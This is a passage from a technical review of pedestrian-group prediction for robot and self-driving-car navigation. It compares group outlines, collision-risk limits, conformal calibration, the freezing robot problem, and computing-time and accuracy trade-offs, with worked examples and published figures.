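G-MPC, the robot navigation system that Wang and colleagues presented in 2021, represents a group by an outline. The system first gives each pedestrian an egg-shaped personal space, which is larger in front than behind and grows with speed. In the settings for four of the five test scenes, the space extends the following distances from the person's centre:

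| | Ahead | To each side | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.3 m/s | 1.35 m | 1.10 m | 0.95 m |
| Standing still | 0.59 m | 0.48 m | 0.42 m |

G-MPC then draws the smallest convex shape that contains all the members' spaces. Two companions walking 0.8 m apart get an outline 3.0 m wide. Unlike a mean with a covariance, the outline always includes the members. It also includes any gaps between them, so the robot will avoid passing between two companions even if there is room.

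To forecast the outline, the software draws it as a filled shape in each of the last eight images of a sequence. A neural network then predicts the next eight images, giving each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The software keeps the pixels with values of at least 0.5 and converts the edge of the shape they form back into an outline in metres.

Wang and colleagues compared this network with a simple method that moves the last outline at the velocity of its centre. They scored each forecast by dividing the area it shared with the true shape by the total area the two covered together. Averaged over the eight steps, the network scored between 87% and 92% on five pedestrian scenes, and the simple method scored between 84% and 90%. At the last step, the network's advantage was only one or two percentage points.

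A better network wouldn't necessarily give the robot better information about the uncertainty. If a group has a 0.3 probability of crossing, a well-trained network should give the road pixels a value of about 0.3. The 0.5 limit then deletes those pixels, so the outline shows the group waiting at the kerb.

The personal spaces don't compensate for this. They represent how much room people like to have, and they shrink when people stop. The outline around two friends standing 1 m back from the lane ends 0.4 m short of it, even though someone who has stopped at a kerb is harder to predict than someone walking steadily along the pavement.

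### The visible edge

Predicting whole outlines takes time, and in a dense crowd the robot can't see everyone. Wang and Steinfeld therefore replaced the outline with a shape based on the part of the group that faces the robot. The software finds the group's closest, leftmost and rightmost visible members and draws a personal space around each. As seen from the robot, it takes the closest point of the first space, the leftmost point of the second and the rightmost point of the third. Two straight lines join these points to form the visible edge, and two more points 1 m farther back complete a pentagon.

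The system has to forecast only the three points on the visible edge, however many people are in the group. It uses Social-GAN, a neural predictor of pedestrian paths, and draws a new pentagon at each future step. The three points can also come straight from lidar returns, without software that detects and tracks each person. But the points may not follow any one person's path, because the closest point can jump from one person to another as the robot moves. This is a drawback because Social-GAN was trained on the paths of individual people.

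The pentagon also leaves out most of a deep group. If a crowd stretches 4 m back from its visible edge, the pentagon covers roughly the first metre. This suits a slow robot, which will see more of the crowd as it goes round, better than a car, because a child hidden behind two adults may be the next person to step out.

Wang and Steinfeld simulated a robot moving among recorded pedestrians, who didn't react to it. The robot's minimum distance from pedestrians averaged 1.62 m with forecasts from G-MPC's network, 1.68 m when the software moved each group's outline at constant velocity, and 1.56 m with no forecast. In these tests, the large outlines probably kept the robot at a distance by themselves, so small errors in their predicted positions mattered less.

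### Costs, limits and forbidden regions

Both robot systems use a cost for getting close to a group. The planner tries out combinations of twelve directions, three speeds and three rates of turning, and scores each future position by

$$J = \lambda \times (\text{distance to goal}) + (1 - \lambda)\,e^{-D}$$

where $D$ is the distance in metres to the nearest group's outline. With the weight $\lambda$ at 0.65, which Wang and colleagues used for pedestrians who don't react, passing 1 m from the outline instead of 2 m adds 0.08 to the cost. That equals the cost of being 12 cm farther from the goal. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, which they used for pedestrians who do react, it equals 54 cm. The planner can always accept more closeness in return for more progress, and the designer sets the exchange rate.

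Wang and colleagues write that a path earns no credit for progress made after it enters a group, but their printed formula sets the goal cost to zero inside a group. This would reward the robot for driving into one, so the software probably implements the rule described in the text.

A planner can instead put a limit on the probability of a collision. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, do this for a robot among individual pedestrians. The robot and the pedestrian each have a radius of 0.2 m, so they collide if their centres come within 0.4 m of each other. This defines a disc with an area $A$ of 0.50 m². The collision probability is roughly this area times the forecast density at the robot's position. Keeping it at or below a limit $p_{\text{col}}$ requires

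$$d^2 \ge -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{\det(2\pi\Sigma)}\;\frac{p_{\text{col}}}{A}\right)$$

where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the forecast position measured in standard deviations. For a limit of 1% and a forecast that is equally uncertain in every direction, the formula gives these distances:

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Distance the robot must keep |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.3 m |
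| 1 m | 2.0 m |
| 2 m | 2.4 m |
| 3 m | none |

As the forecast becomes more uncertain, the required distance grows at first, then disappears. With a standard deviation of 3 m, no single spot has even a 1% chance of containing the pedestrian, so the formula would let the robot drive straight through the forecast position.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also require the robot to stay at least 0.8 m from any forecast position, which prevents this. In their tests they set the probability limit at 20%. For a circular forecast, that limit never requires a distance of more than 0.54 m, so the 0.8 m rule is always stricter. The probability limit has an effect only when the forecast is stretched in one direction.

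The fixed distance is an example of a forbidden region. The planner rejects every path that enters it, however much time the path would save. A designer could treat a group's outline in the same way, but this works only if the outline is accurate. The planner may not slow the car when it should if the outline is too small, and an outline that is too large may leave the car no path.

A planner would also be wrong to apply the probability limit to a group's covariance, because the formula is meant for a distribution that represents one person. The planner would count a group of four as one person, and the more widely the four were spread, the lower the density would be at each point.

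### Several futures for each group

The James-Bakolas filter and the two outline methods each predict only one future for a group. *Real-Time Predictive Modeling and Robust Avoidance of Pedestrians with Uncertain, Changing Intentions* (Ferguson, Luders and colleagues, 2014) shows how a planner can use several possible futures for each individual pedestrian.

The researchers recorded people at a crossing walking in four patterns, defined by which pavement they were on and whether they crossed. From five recordings of each pattern, the software learned the typical velocities at every position and their uncertainty. It then tracked a new pedestrian and updated the probability of each pattern as the person moved. If the last few positions no longer fitted the current pattern, the software stopped relying on the older ones. This helped it correct its prediction when a pedestrian started to cross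 and then turned back.

The planner treats each possible behaviour as a separate obstacle and multiplies the risk of hitting that obstacle by the probability of the behaviour. If a pedestrian has a 0.3 probability of crossing, and a car following the path would hit a crossing pedestrian with a probability of 0.5, the path's risk is 0.15. The planner limits the risk at each time step and also over the whole path, because a 1% risk at each of twelve steps can add up to 12%.

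Ferguson and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot at a mock crossing. While the pedestrian seemed likely to stay on the pavement, the robot planned to drive straight to its goal. When the pedestrian became likely to cross, the robot planned to stop before the crossing and waited there until the person was out of the way. A car that relied on the spread of a group would get no warning that a pedestrian had become likely to cross.

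The same method could work for groups, with behaviours such as "all wait" and "all cross" instead of individual ones. This could improve the planner's estimate of risk. Suppose four friends each have a 0.02 probability of stepping out in front of the car, and the limit on total risk is 0.05. A planner that adds their separate risks gets 0.08 and has to slow down. If the friends always step out together or not at all, the probability that anyone steps out is 0.02 and the car can continue.

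But the prediction also needs to include futures in which the group splits. In the earlier example of four pedestrians whose decisions are partly linked, the probability was 0.47 that nobody steps out and 0.15 that all four do, which leaves 0.38 for futures in which some cross and some stay. A planner that considered only "all wait" and "all cross" would ignore outcomes that together have more than a one-in-three chance of happening, including those in which a second person follows late.

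### Calibrated regions

Even if the set of predicted futures is right, the region around each one may be the wrong size. If a two-dimensional Gaussian forecast is correct, the true position falls within one standard deviation 39% of the time, within two 86% of the time and within three 99% of the time. James and Bakolas draw their groups' regions at three standard deviations, but the 99% figure applies only if the covariance accurately describes the forecast's errors.

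Ordinary neural predictors often fail this test too. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues checked Social LSTM on four sets of pedestrian recordings. Its three-standard-deviation regions contained the true position about 89% of the time on average, and 82% on the worst set. The usual training method rewards the network for both a small covariance and a small error, and can get the balance wrong. A different training method from earlier work made the regions too large, so that the one-standard-deviation region contained 74% of true positions instead of the expected 39%.

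The researchers retrained four predictors with a penalty for regions that contained the wrong share of true positions. They then put a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians. Its success rate rose in 10 of the 16 combinations of predictor and dataset, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 1. In one case, retraining raised the average prediction error from 1.14 to 3.25 m, yet the robot reached its goal without a collision in 91% of runs instead of 80%, a difference of about five runs out of only 44. The robot also took longer routes.

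Conformal prediction corrects the size of a region after training. In its basic form, the software collects a predictor's past errors and finds the distance that, say, 95% of them stay within. It then draws a region of that radius round each new forecast. *CoCoNav* (2026), which describes a robot navigation system, notes that the errors don't have to follow any particular distribution. The guarantee does require what *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) calls exchangeability, which means that the old and new errors could have come in any order, so nothing important has changed between them. For example, a radius calibrated on a quiet campus may be too small outside a school.

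CoCoNav therefore updates the size of the region as new errors come in. Li, Guo and Li (2026) do the same in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, and also adjust the region's shape. For each pedestrian and each forecast step, their software collects the errors, finds the direction in which they tend to be largest, and uses this to draw an ellipse. If forecasts are usually within 0.6 m along a person's path and 0.2 m to the side, a circle that covers both has an area of 1.1 m², while an ellipse has an area of 0.4 m².

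A simple rule then adjusts the scale $q$ of the ellipse after every observation:

$$q \leftarrow q + \gamma\,(\text{miss} - \alpha)$$

Here "miss" is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the share of misses the designer will accept, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.05, a miss increases the scale by 0.045 and a hit reduces it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the scale settles where about 10% of observations are misses. The software runs this rule with several values of $\gamma$ and uses whichever has been working best.

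In simulated crowds that moved differently from those in training, the ellipses contained the true position 3 to 6 percentage points more often than adaptive circles, with 60% less area. The software limits the scale to 1, so no ellipse can be larger than 3.1 m². This keeps the regions manageable but prevents them from covering a very large error, such as a forecast that someone will wait when they walk 3.6 m into the road.

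Li and colleagues' ellipses surround individual pedestrians, but a designer could calibrate a group's outline in a similar way. After each forecast, the software would measure the farthest any member ended up outside the predicted outline. If that distance was at most 0.6 m for 95% of past groups, the software would enlarge each new outline by 0.6 m. The outline would then account for forecast errors, which the members' spread doesn't measure.

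Even with calibration, the planner would need several predicted futures. Suppose 100 groups stop at a kerb, and five of them cross in front of the car. A region that covers only the pavement contains 95 of the 100 groups, so it meets a 95% target but misses every group that crosses. A single region large enough to include the five would cover the road every time, and the car would brake for all 100. With separate futures, the planner can compare the probability of crossing with its risk limit and respond to the groups that are likely to step out.

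### The freezing robot problem

Larger regions make collisions less likely, but they can also block every path the robot could take. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem. Once a scene becomes complicated enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements, even though a safe path usually exists.

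One cause is that uncertainty grows with the prediction horizon. Suppose a predictor assumes that a pedestrian's velocity is constant, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s in every direction. After 4 s, a region of three standard deviations has a radius of 3.6 m. The regions around a few pedestrians on either side of a 3.5 m lane are then enough to block it, even if all of them are walking along the pavement. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion", in which the combined regions block every possible movement.

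Some researchers made the regions smaller by modelling each person more precisely. Others did so by holding the uncertainty at its present level however far ahead they forecast, reasoning that the robot would soon have new measurements and could plan again. Trautman accepts that smaller regions work in sparse crowds, but argues that even perfect forecasts of each person wouldn't solve the problem in dense ones.

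A row of people walking side by side shows why. Four friends spread over 2.6 m, as in Toulouse, take up about 3.2 m including their bodies. In a corridor 4 m wide, they leave 0.4 m on each side, too little for a robot 0.6 m wide. If the robot predicts exactly where they will walk and assumes they won't change course, it finds no path, but the friends would probably move 40 cm to one side and let it through. In a cafeteria, one of Trautman's robots ran into a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

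Grouping can make this worse. If the four friends walk at 1.3 m/s, G-MPC's outline round them is 4.8 m wide, which is wider than the corridor. Wang and colleagues saw the effect in tests where the robot had to cross a stream of recorded pedestrians who couldn't react to it. G-MPC succeeded in 82 to 95% of runs, depending on the scene, while a planner that forecast each person at constant velocity succeeded in 96 to 100%. Most of G-MPC's failures were timeouts. With simulated pedestrians who made room for the robot, G-MPC succeeded in 96 to 99% of crossings. In Wang and Steinfeld's later tests, the same system succeeded in 99.8% of runs even among pedestrians who didn't react, so how often it freezes also depends on the details of the planner and the test.

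G-MPC partly addresses one form of the problem. If the robot is inside a group's outline, the software shrinks the personal spaces in steps until the robot is outside. For someone walking at 1.3 m/s, the space ahead of them can shrink from 1.35 m to 0.51 m. This lets the planner find a way out, but it does not move the robot any farther from the people.

Trautman's solution is to forecast the paths of the robot and the people together. His model gives a higher probability to combinations of paths in which they all make room for one another. The robot then follows its path in the most probable combination. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) uses the same principle with a model trained on pedestrian recordings, and the robot replans after each new observation.

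Trautman tested his model on a robot over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. At a density of nearly one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation would give, because the diners decided for themselves whether to make room.

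Later systems differ in how they represent cooperation. *SICNav* (2023) assumes that each person will avoid collisions by a geometric rule, similar to the one in GAMMA, and calculates the robot's path and people's responses to it together. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) instead adjusts whole probability distributions. It narrows a person's distribution if they have already moved far out of the robot's way, to show that they are unwilling to move much farther. *Frozone* (2020) notes that other researchers have tried better motion predictors, trained navigation policies and learning from demonstrations, but often tested these methods only in simulation or with fixed cameras that a robot wouldn't have.

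A car can't rely on cooperation as much as a robot in a cafeteria can. If the robot wrongly expects someone to step aside, it can stop within a short distance, but a car travelling at 10 m/s needs about 12.5 m. Stopping for people at a crossing is often right, so a car that waits there hasn't necessarily frozen. It has a problem if the group is only chatting on the pavement and the forecast region keeps covering the road. The car could then slow down enough to be able to stop, edge forward and see whether the group reacts. Companions in Sydney often made way for a vehicle, but it was moving at only 2 m/s.

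## Measuring what grouping costs and saves in computing time

James and Bakolas also argue that grouping saves computing time, which is limited because a tracker like Autoware's sends a new list of road users every 0.1 s. A car at 10 m/s travels a metre in that time. The possible saving depends on how much of the computation grows with the number of road users.

### Where the time goes

In many learned predictors, most of the computation grows with the number of road users. For each one, the software converts the map and everyone else's positions into coordinates centred on that road user, then runs the encoder again. Kim, Mahjourian and colleagues (2022) point out in *StopNet* that the latency of such predictors, the time from input to forecast, grows in proportion to the number of road users. The number of pairs that could interact grows faster, from 10 among five road users to 1,225 among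 fifty. Each additional road user also slows the planner by adding several possible paths to check.

*PRANK* (Biktairov, Stebelev and colleagues, 2020) describes a predictor from the Russian company Yandex that draws the surroundings of one vehicle as a stack of images, encodes them as 64 numbers, and looks for the best matches among two million recorded paths. Forecasting five vehicles took about 200 ms, or 40 ms each. The search took less than 3 ms, and drawing and encoding the images took most of the rest. At 40 ms per forecast, grouping the seventeen road users at the crossing into eight units would save 360 ms.

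### Counting the saving for twelve pedestrians

James and Bakolas's filter takes much less computing time than this because it moves sample points with a formula instead of running a neural network. Giving each of the twelve pedestrians a separate filter requires nine points per pedestrian, or 108 in total. Three groups of four require only five points per group, or 15 in total, if the software uses each group's mean and its four members as the sample points.

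Fifteen points may be too few. The state has four numbers, but four members can differ from their mean in at most three independent directions, so their covariance can't have full rank. If the software added points until each group had the usual nine, the total would be 27.

The saving is smaller with realistic groups of companions. In the table, the Milan crossing is assumed to have eight people alone and two pairs, and the shopping street in Toulouse is assumed to have four people alone, one pair and two groups of three.

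| Twelve pedestrians as | Units | Sample points, members only | Sample points, filled to nine | Pairs of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 12 | 108 | 108 | 66 |
| Three groups of four | 3 | 15 | 27 | 3 |
| Shopping-street mix | 7 | 47 | 63 | 21 |
| Milan mix | 10 | 78 | 90 | 45 |

Forming the groups also takes computing time. At every step of the forecast, James and Bakolas's algorithm calculates the cost from each road user to every other one, which is 12 × 11 = 132 costs for twelve pedestrians. It also runs tests for merging groups. Detection and tracking still have to process every person, because the algorithm needs their positions and velocities.

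By a rough estimate, grouping removes more than 80% of the work, but this saves only about 2 ms out of every 100. Suppose each sample point responds to all eleven other pedestrians. The separate filters then calculate 108 × 11 = 1,188 repulsive forces per step. If the sample points of three groups respond only to the centres of the other two groups, there are 15 × 2 = 30 forces to calculate. Suppose also that each force or cost takes 50 arithmetic operations, on a processor that performs a billion per second. A 4 s forecast in steps of 0.1 s then takes 2.4 ms with separate filters and about 0.3 ms with groups. Most of the 0.3 ms is spent calculating the 132 costs.

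### What James and Bakolas timed

James and Bakolas timed their software on three pedestrian scenes less than 2 s long. They compared their own grouping method with DBSCAN using distance alone.

| Scene | James and Bakolas's grouping | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0477 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.0110 |
| 3 | 0.0064 | 0.0094 |

The method was between 1.5 and 7 times as fast as the version it was compared with. But both versions form groups, so the comparison doesn't show whether grouping is faster than forecasting everyone separately. Running the same filter with each pedestrian as a group of one would have tested that.

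James and Bakolas also don't give the unit of time, the computer or the number of pedestrians. If the unit is seconds, their method took 5 to 7 ms per scene, and the difference would matter for driving only if a version without groups were many times slower.

### What the robot study timed

Wang and Steinfeld compared forecasts of individuals with forecasts of groups within the same kind of planner. They used a server with an Intel Xeon Silver 4214R processor and an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics processor (GPU). The simulator gave the robot everyone's exact position, and the test area had at least five pedestrians. Each range below covers both pedestrians who reacted to the robot and those who didn't.

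| What the planner used | Time per planning step |
|---|---|
| Individuals at constant velocity | under 0.001 s |
| Individuals forecast by Social-GAN | 0.050–0.051 s |
| Group outlines without a forecast | 0.037–0.042 s |
| Group outlines at constant velocity | 0.284–0.332 s |
| Group outlines around Social-GAN forecasts | 0.359–0.389 s |
| Visible edges | 0.153–0.190 s |
| G-MPC | 0.571–0.841 s |

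Grouping made the planner slower in both like-for-like comparisons. With constant-velocity prediction, computing time rose from under 0.001 s to about 0.3 s. With Social-GAN, it rose sevenfold. The Social-GAN version forecasts each person first and then forms groups from the predicted positions, so it runs the full individual prediction as well as the grouping.

Wang and Steinfeld don't time each operation separately, but the differences between the rows roughly indicate how long each takes. Forming the current groups, drawing their outlines and planning around them takes about 0.04 s. Moving the outlines at constant velocity adds 0.25 to 0.29 s. The motion is trivial to calculate, so the extra time probably goes on handling a separate set of shapes for each past and future step. G-MPC's neural network adds a further 0.29 to 0.51 s, because the software has to draw every group as a series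 of images, run the network and convert the predicted images back into outlines.

Checking paths against group shapes can also take more computation than checking them against individual people. The planner tests 108 combinations of direction, speed and turning rate over eight future steps, which gives 864 robot positions. For each position, it calculates one distance per person if it treats people as points, or five per group, one for each side, if it treats groups as pentagons. Pentagons therefore need fewer distance calculations only when the average group has more than five members.

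The visible-edge method is faster than the other group forecasts because its shapes are simple. It doesn't necessarily forecast fewer points than there are people. Every group has three points, so a group of four needs three forecasts instead of four. But if the same rule applies to people on their own, each of them needs three forecasts instead of one, and the Milan mix would need 30 forecasts for twelve people.

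When Wang and Steinfeld replaced the exact positions with simulated lidar scans, the software had to group individual laser points, and G-MPC's computing time rose to between 1.34 and 1.77 s. A car moving at 10 m/s travels at least 13 m in that time. The visible-edge method became faster, taking 0.115 to 0.131 s, because people in front hid some of the groups behind them, leaving fewer to process.

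With lidar, grouping could also save work in earlier processing steps, because the visible-edge method doesn't need software that detects and tracks each person. On a real robot with an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact onboard computer, the method produced group shapes about 20 times a second among six people walking in pairs. The robot's top speed was 0.8 m/s, so it moved at most about 4 cm between updates, while a car at 10 m/s would move about 50 cm.

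### Encoding the scene once

Grouping reduces the number of times a predictor has to encode the scene, and a shared encoder reduces it to one. When Biktairov and colleagues gave PRANK a shared encoder, it forecast the motion of 50 vehicles in 200 ms, the time it had previously needed for five, with almost no loss of accuracy.

StopNet, which Kim and colleagues developed at Waymo, uses a shared encoder from the start. It divides an area of 160 by 160 m into a grid of 80 by 80 square columns. It takes 64 points from inside each road user's outline, plus points along the lanes and at the traffic lights, and assigns each point to a column. A small network turns the points in each column into one vector, and a larger network processes the whole grid of vectors once. To forecast each road user's motion, a decoder cuts out the part of the result centred on that road user.

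This last step still happens once per road user, but it takes little of the total time. Kim and colleagues therefore found that StopNet's latency stays almost flat as the number of road users grows, while the latency of a predictor that encodes each road user separately climbs steadily. They designed StopNet for scenes with hundreds of road users, such as the street outside a stadium.

The shared encoder didn't make forecasts less accurate in crowded scenes. On Waymo recordings with at least 20 road users each, StopNet's best-of-6 ADE was 0.51 m, compared with 0.53 and 0.58 m for two predictors that encode the scene separately for each road user. On Argoverse, where each scene has only one vehicle to predict, StopNet's error was 0.83 m, compared with 0.80 m for a predictor with separate encoding.

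ModeSeq also gives each road user and map element a vector that the whole scene shares. The number of attention scores still grows with the number of pairs, but the model doesn't have to reprocess the map for each person.

### Treating a crowd as occupied space

StopNet can also produce occupancy grids. Kim and colleagues argue that a grid lets the planner handle a whole crowd in a fixed amount of computing time, without examining each person's paths. The software also doesn't have to decide which people form a group.

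The fixed amount of computation is large when few people are around. Mahjourian and colleagues use a grid of 160,000 cells. For each cell, their network outputs a probability and a two-component motion vector at ten future times, separately for pedestrians and vehicles, which makes 9.6 million numbers in total. Predicting six paths for each of twelve pedestrians, with ten two-coordinate positions per path, takes only 1,440 numbers.

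A grid makes up for some of this when the planner uses it. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers about 200 cells, so checking one position takes about 200 look-ups, however many people are nearby. Checking the same position against individual forecasts takes six comparisons per person, so the grid needs fewer steps when more than about 33 people are nearby, although a look-up and a comparison don't take equally long. Kim and colleagues note that individual paths can be faster to process in scenes with few road users.

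Mahjourian and colleagues save memory and computing time by pointing the arrows backwards, to where the road user in a cell would have come from. If a car may either turn or go straight on, the cells on both routes can point back to the same place, so each cell needs only one arrow. With forward arrows, each cell would need several, each with a probability. The amount of computation needed to trace the arrows back and identify a road user depends on the number of cells and time steps, not the number of people.

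Grids are much less accurate for pedestrians than for vehicles. Kim and colleagues scored StopNet's grids on a scale where 1 is perfect. The grids got 0.87 at 3 s and 0.73 at 6 s for vehicles, but only 0.56 and 0.27 for pedestrians. A pedestrian covers just a few cells, so a forecast half a metre off can miss all of them.

### Ranking road users by importance

Another way to save time is to forecast only a few road users in detail, because most road users don't affect the car's plan. Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022), in *Importance is in your attention*, examined 2,000 recorded scenes. They counted a road user as relevant if a predictor gave it at least a tenth of the attention when forecasting the self-driving car's own path. Half of the scenes had at most two relevant road users, and 90% had at most three.

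Hazard and colleagues get this ranking with almost no extra computation, because the predictor calculates the attention weights anyway. When they removed the top-ranked road user from a scene, the car's predicted path tended to change more if that road user's weight had been high (correlation 0.48). The weights are available only after the encoder has run, so using them can save time in the planner but not in the encoder.

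Refaat, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation*, rank road users before the heavy computation starts. To create training data, they ran Waymo's planner in simulation with detailed forecasts for every road user and recorded which ones made it change its path. They then trained a system to predict this from simpler information, such as each road user's type, speed and distance from the car's path. A neural network also processes an overhead image of the scene. It takes about 10 ms, so it runs in parallel and the ranking uses its output from the previous cycle.

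The ranking step can then sort thousands of road users in about 0.5 ms. It put one of the most relevant road users first in 87% of cases, compared with 22% for a simple rule that favoured whoever would reach the car's path soonest. Road users further down the list still get a forecast, but from a model that needs less computation and may be less accurate.

Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, measure importance by how much one road user's path affects the forecast for another:

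$$I(A, B) = \sum_{a} p(a) \sum_{b} p(b \mid a)\,\ln\frac{p(b \mid a)}{p(b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are possible paths of road users $A$ and $B$. Suppose the self-driving car is equally likely to change lane or stay where it is. A driver behind brakes with a probability of 0.9 if it changes lane and 0.1 if it doesn't. The score is 0.37. For a driver two lanes away whose probability of braking is 0.1 in both cases, it is zero.

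Tolstaya and colleagues used recordings that typically had 10 to 32 cars per scene. They forecast only the highest-scoring cars and kept the others as background information for the network. This made forecasts of the self-driving car's path slightly more accurate, as long as the network still forecast at least the top three cars. When they removed the other cars from the scene completely, choosing cars by score worked better than choosing them by distance for up to four cars, but worse for larger numbers. Keeping the other cars as background is therefore safer than removing them.

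Choosing which road users to consider can take most of the computing time. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Interaction Modeling for Trajectory Prediction via Agent Selection and Physical Coefficient*, keep at most four neighbours for each vehicle, chosen by lane. This reduced total latency from 23.2 to 9.8 ms on a dataset with up to 25 road users within 30 m, but raised it from 7.5 to 7.8 ms on another with at most five within 45 m. In both cases the prediction network took less than 1 ms, and sorting and filtering the neighbours took nearly all the rest. Grouping has the same weakness, because the software has to sort road users into groups before it can save any time.

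Ranking individuals can also give companions forecasts of different detail. If two friends are at a kerb, the one nearer the car may get a detailed forecast and the other a quick one, although the second friend is likely to follow the first. A simple form of grouping could help by moving companions of a high-ranked pedestrian up the list.

### Compressing the predictor

A designer can also reduce the computing time each forecast takes without changing the number of forecasts. Duan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN-T*, train a large "teacher" network and then a small "student" network to imitate it. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's forecasts, internal features, attention between road users and choice of manoeuvres. Further training in a simulator rewards the student for avoiding collisions, driving comfortably and making progress, to correct mistakes it may have copied from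 the teacher.

The student has 6.2 times fewer parameters than the teacher and is 3.7 times as fast. It takes 14.6 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, the same type of computer that Wang and Steinfeld's robot has.

| Method | Road users | Hardware | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRANK, separate encoding | 5 | RTX 2080 Ti, one processor core | 200 ms |
| PRANK, shared encoding | 50 | RTX 2080 Ti, one processor core | 200 ms |
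| StopNet | Designed for hundreds | Not stated | Nearly constant |
| Refaat and colleagues' ranking | Thousands | Xeon W-2135, Tesla V100 | 0.5 ms, plus 10 ms in parallel |
| Huang and colleagues' selection | Up to 25 nearby | Not stated | 9.8 ms (23.2 ms without selection) |
| Huang and colleagues' selection | Up to 5 nearby | Not stated | 7.8 ms (7.5 ms without selection) |
| MAVEN-T student | Varies | Jetson AGX Orin | 14.6 ms |

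These latencies can't be compared directly across methods, because the methods do different jobs on different computers. The ranking, for example, produces no forecasts. Comparisons within one method, such as PRANK with and without sharing, are more reliable.

### When grouping pays

Suppose a predictor spends a time $c$ on each unit, whether it is a person or a group. Reducing $N$ road users to $M$ units saves time only if

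$$(N - M)\,c > G$$

where $G$ is the time needed to form the groups and handle their shapes. PRANK's figures give a rough idea of $c$, although Biktairov and colleagues tested it only on vehicles. It is 40 ms with separate encoding and at most 4 ms with a shared encoder.

| Twelve pedestrians become | Saving with separate encoding | Largest saving with shared encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 360 ms | 36 ms |
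| 7 units (shopping street) | 200 ms | 20 ms |
| 10 units (Milan) | 80 ms | 8 ms |

In Wang and Steinfeld's tests, planning around group outlines without any forecast took about 40 ms. If that is a fair estimate of $G$, grouping saves time in all three cases with separate encoding but in none with a shared encoder. The two studies used different computers, so the exact break-even point is uncertain. $G$ can also be much smaller. Comparing the positions of twelve people takes only 66 distance calculations, and a planner that needs only each group's mean could skip the outlines.

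Even where grouping saves time, sharing the encoder may save more. Fifty people in groups of four make 13 units, so a predictor that takes 40 ms per unit would need 520 ms, plus the time for grouping. PRANK with a shared encoder forecast fifty vehicles individually in 200 ms.

Grouping makes most sense when the predictor is slow for each road user and can't share its encoding between them, and when the crowd forms a few large groups. It also suits a slow robot that works directly from lidar. A car approaching a crossing may still have to forecast each member of a group, and grouping then adds computing time.

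## Testing whether grouping makes forecasts more accurate

Grouping might be worth its computing time if it made forecasts more accurate. People walking together tend to turn and stop together, so a predictor that takes groups into account should forecast each person's motion better.

A fair test compares the same predictor with and without groups, on scenes that weren't in its training data. Comparing two different predictors isn't enough, because the one with groups may also have a better network. Testing random groups also helps. If they improve the forecast as much as real groups do, the improvement doesn't come from information about who is walking together.

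### The pedestrian recordings

Most of the tests use two sets of recordings. One of them, ETH-UCY, is 54.5 minutes of video from raised cameras, with about 15 people in view on average. Its five scenes are ETH, Hotel, Univ, Zara1 and Zara2. Researchers train a predictor on four scenes and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each scene has been the test scene. The predictor takes 3.2 s of motion as input and forecasts the next 4.8 s. Finet and colleagues report 2,206 pedestrians in the dataset, while Bae and colleagues report 1,536.

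The Stanford Drone dataset has five hours of video filmed from above a university campus, with about eight people in view. It includes cyclists, skateboarders and a few cars. Zou and colleagues train on 60% of its 60 videos, use 20% to choose settings and test on the rest. The videos cover only eight places, so a test video can show a place that also appears in the training videos. Errors on this dataset are measured in pixels.

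Researchers usually report best-of-20 scores on both datasets, and the best ADE and best FDE can come from different paths. The errors below are best-of-20 unless stated otherwise and are written as ADE/FDE.

### Adding groups to four predictors

Bae and colleagues came close to a fair test when they added GP-Graph to four existing predictors and kept each one's training settings.

| Predictor | ETH-UCY, without groups | ETH-UCY, with groups | Stanford Drone, without groups | Stanford Drone, with groups |
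|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCNN | 0.45/0.76 m | 0.29/0.49 m | 20.8/33.2 px | 10.6/20.5 px |
| SGCN | 0.37/0.65 m | 0.23/0.39 m | 25.0/41.5 px | 15.7/32.5 px |
| PECNet | 0.33/0.60 m | 0.29/0.44 m | 10.0/15.8 px | 9.1/13.8 px |
| STAR | 0.26/0.53 m | 0.26/0.44 m | 14.9/28.2 px | 13.7/25.2 px |

Almost every score improved, but by very different amounts. On ETH-UCY, the average error of STGCNN, the weakest of the four models, fell by 36%. STAR, the strongest, had the same average error as before, but its final error fell by 9 cm.

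GP-Graph runs the predictor three times on each scene: once with everyone, once with links only between members of the same group, and once with each group averaged into a single unit. Another network combines the results. The original predictors run only once, so part of the improvement may come from the extra runs rather than from grouping.

In one of the paper's own experiments, Bae and colleagues replaced the group averaging with gPool, a general method that keeps the highest-scoring pedestrians and drops the others. SGCN's final error was 0.65 m with neither method, 0.45 m with gPool and 0.39 m with groups. So a method that doesn't look for companions achieved about three quarters of the improvement, although other parts of the system may still have used the groups.

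More accurate groups made little difference to GP-Graph's forecasts. Its own groups miss about a fifth of the real pairs, but when Bae and colleagues replaced them with the hand-labelled groups, the final error fell by only 1 cm at ETH and 2 cm at Hotel.

### Removing the groups from Socialality

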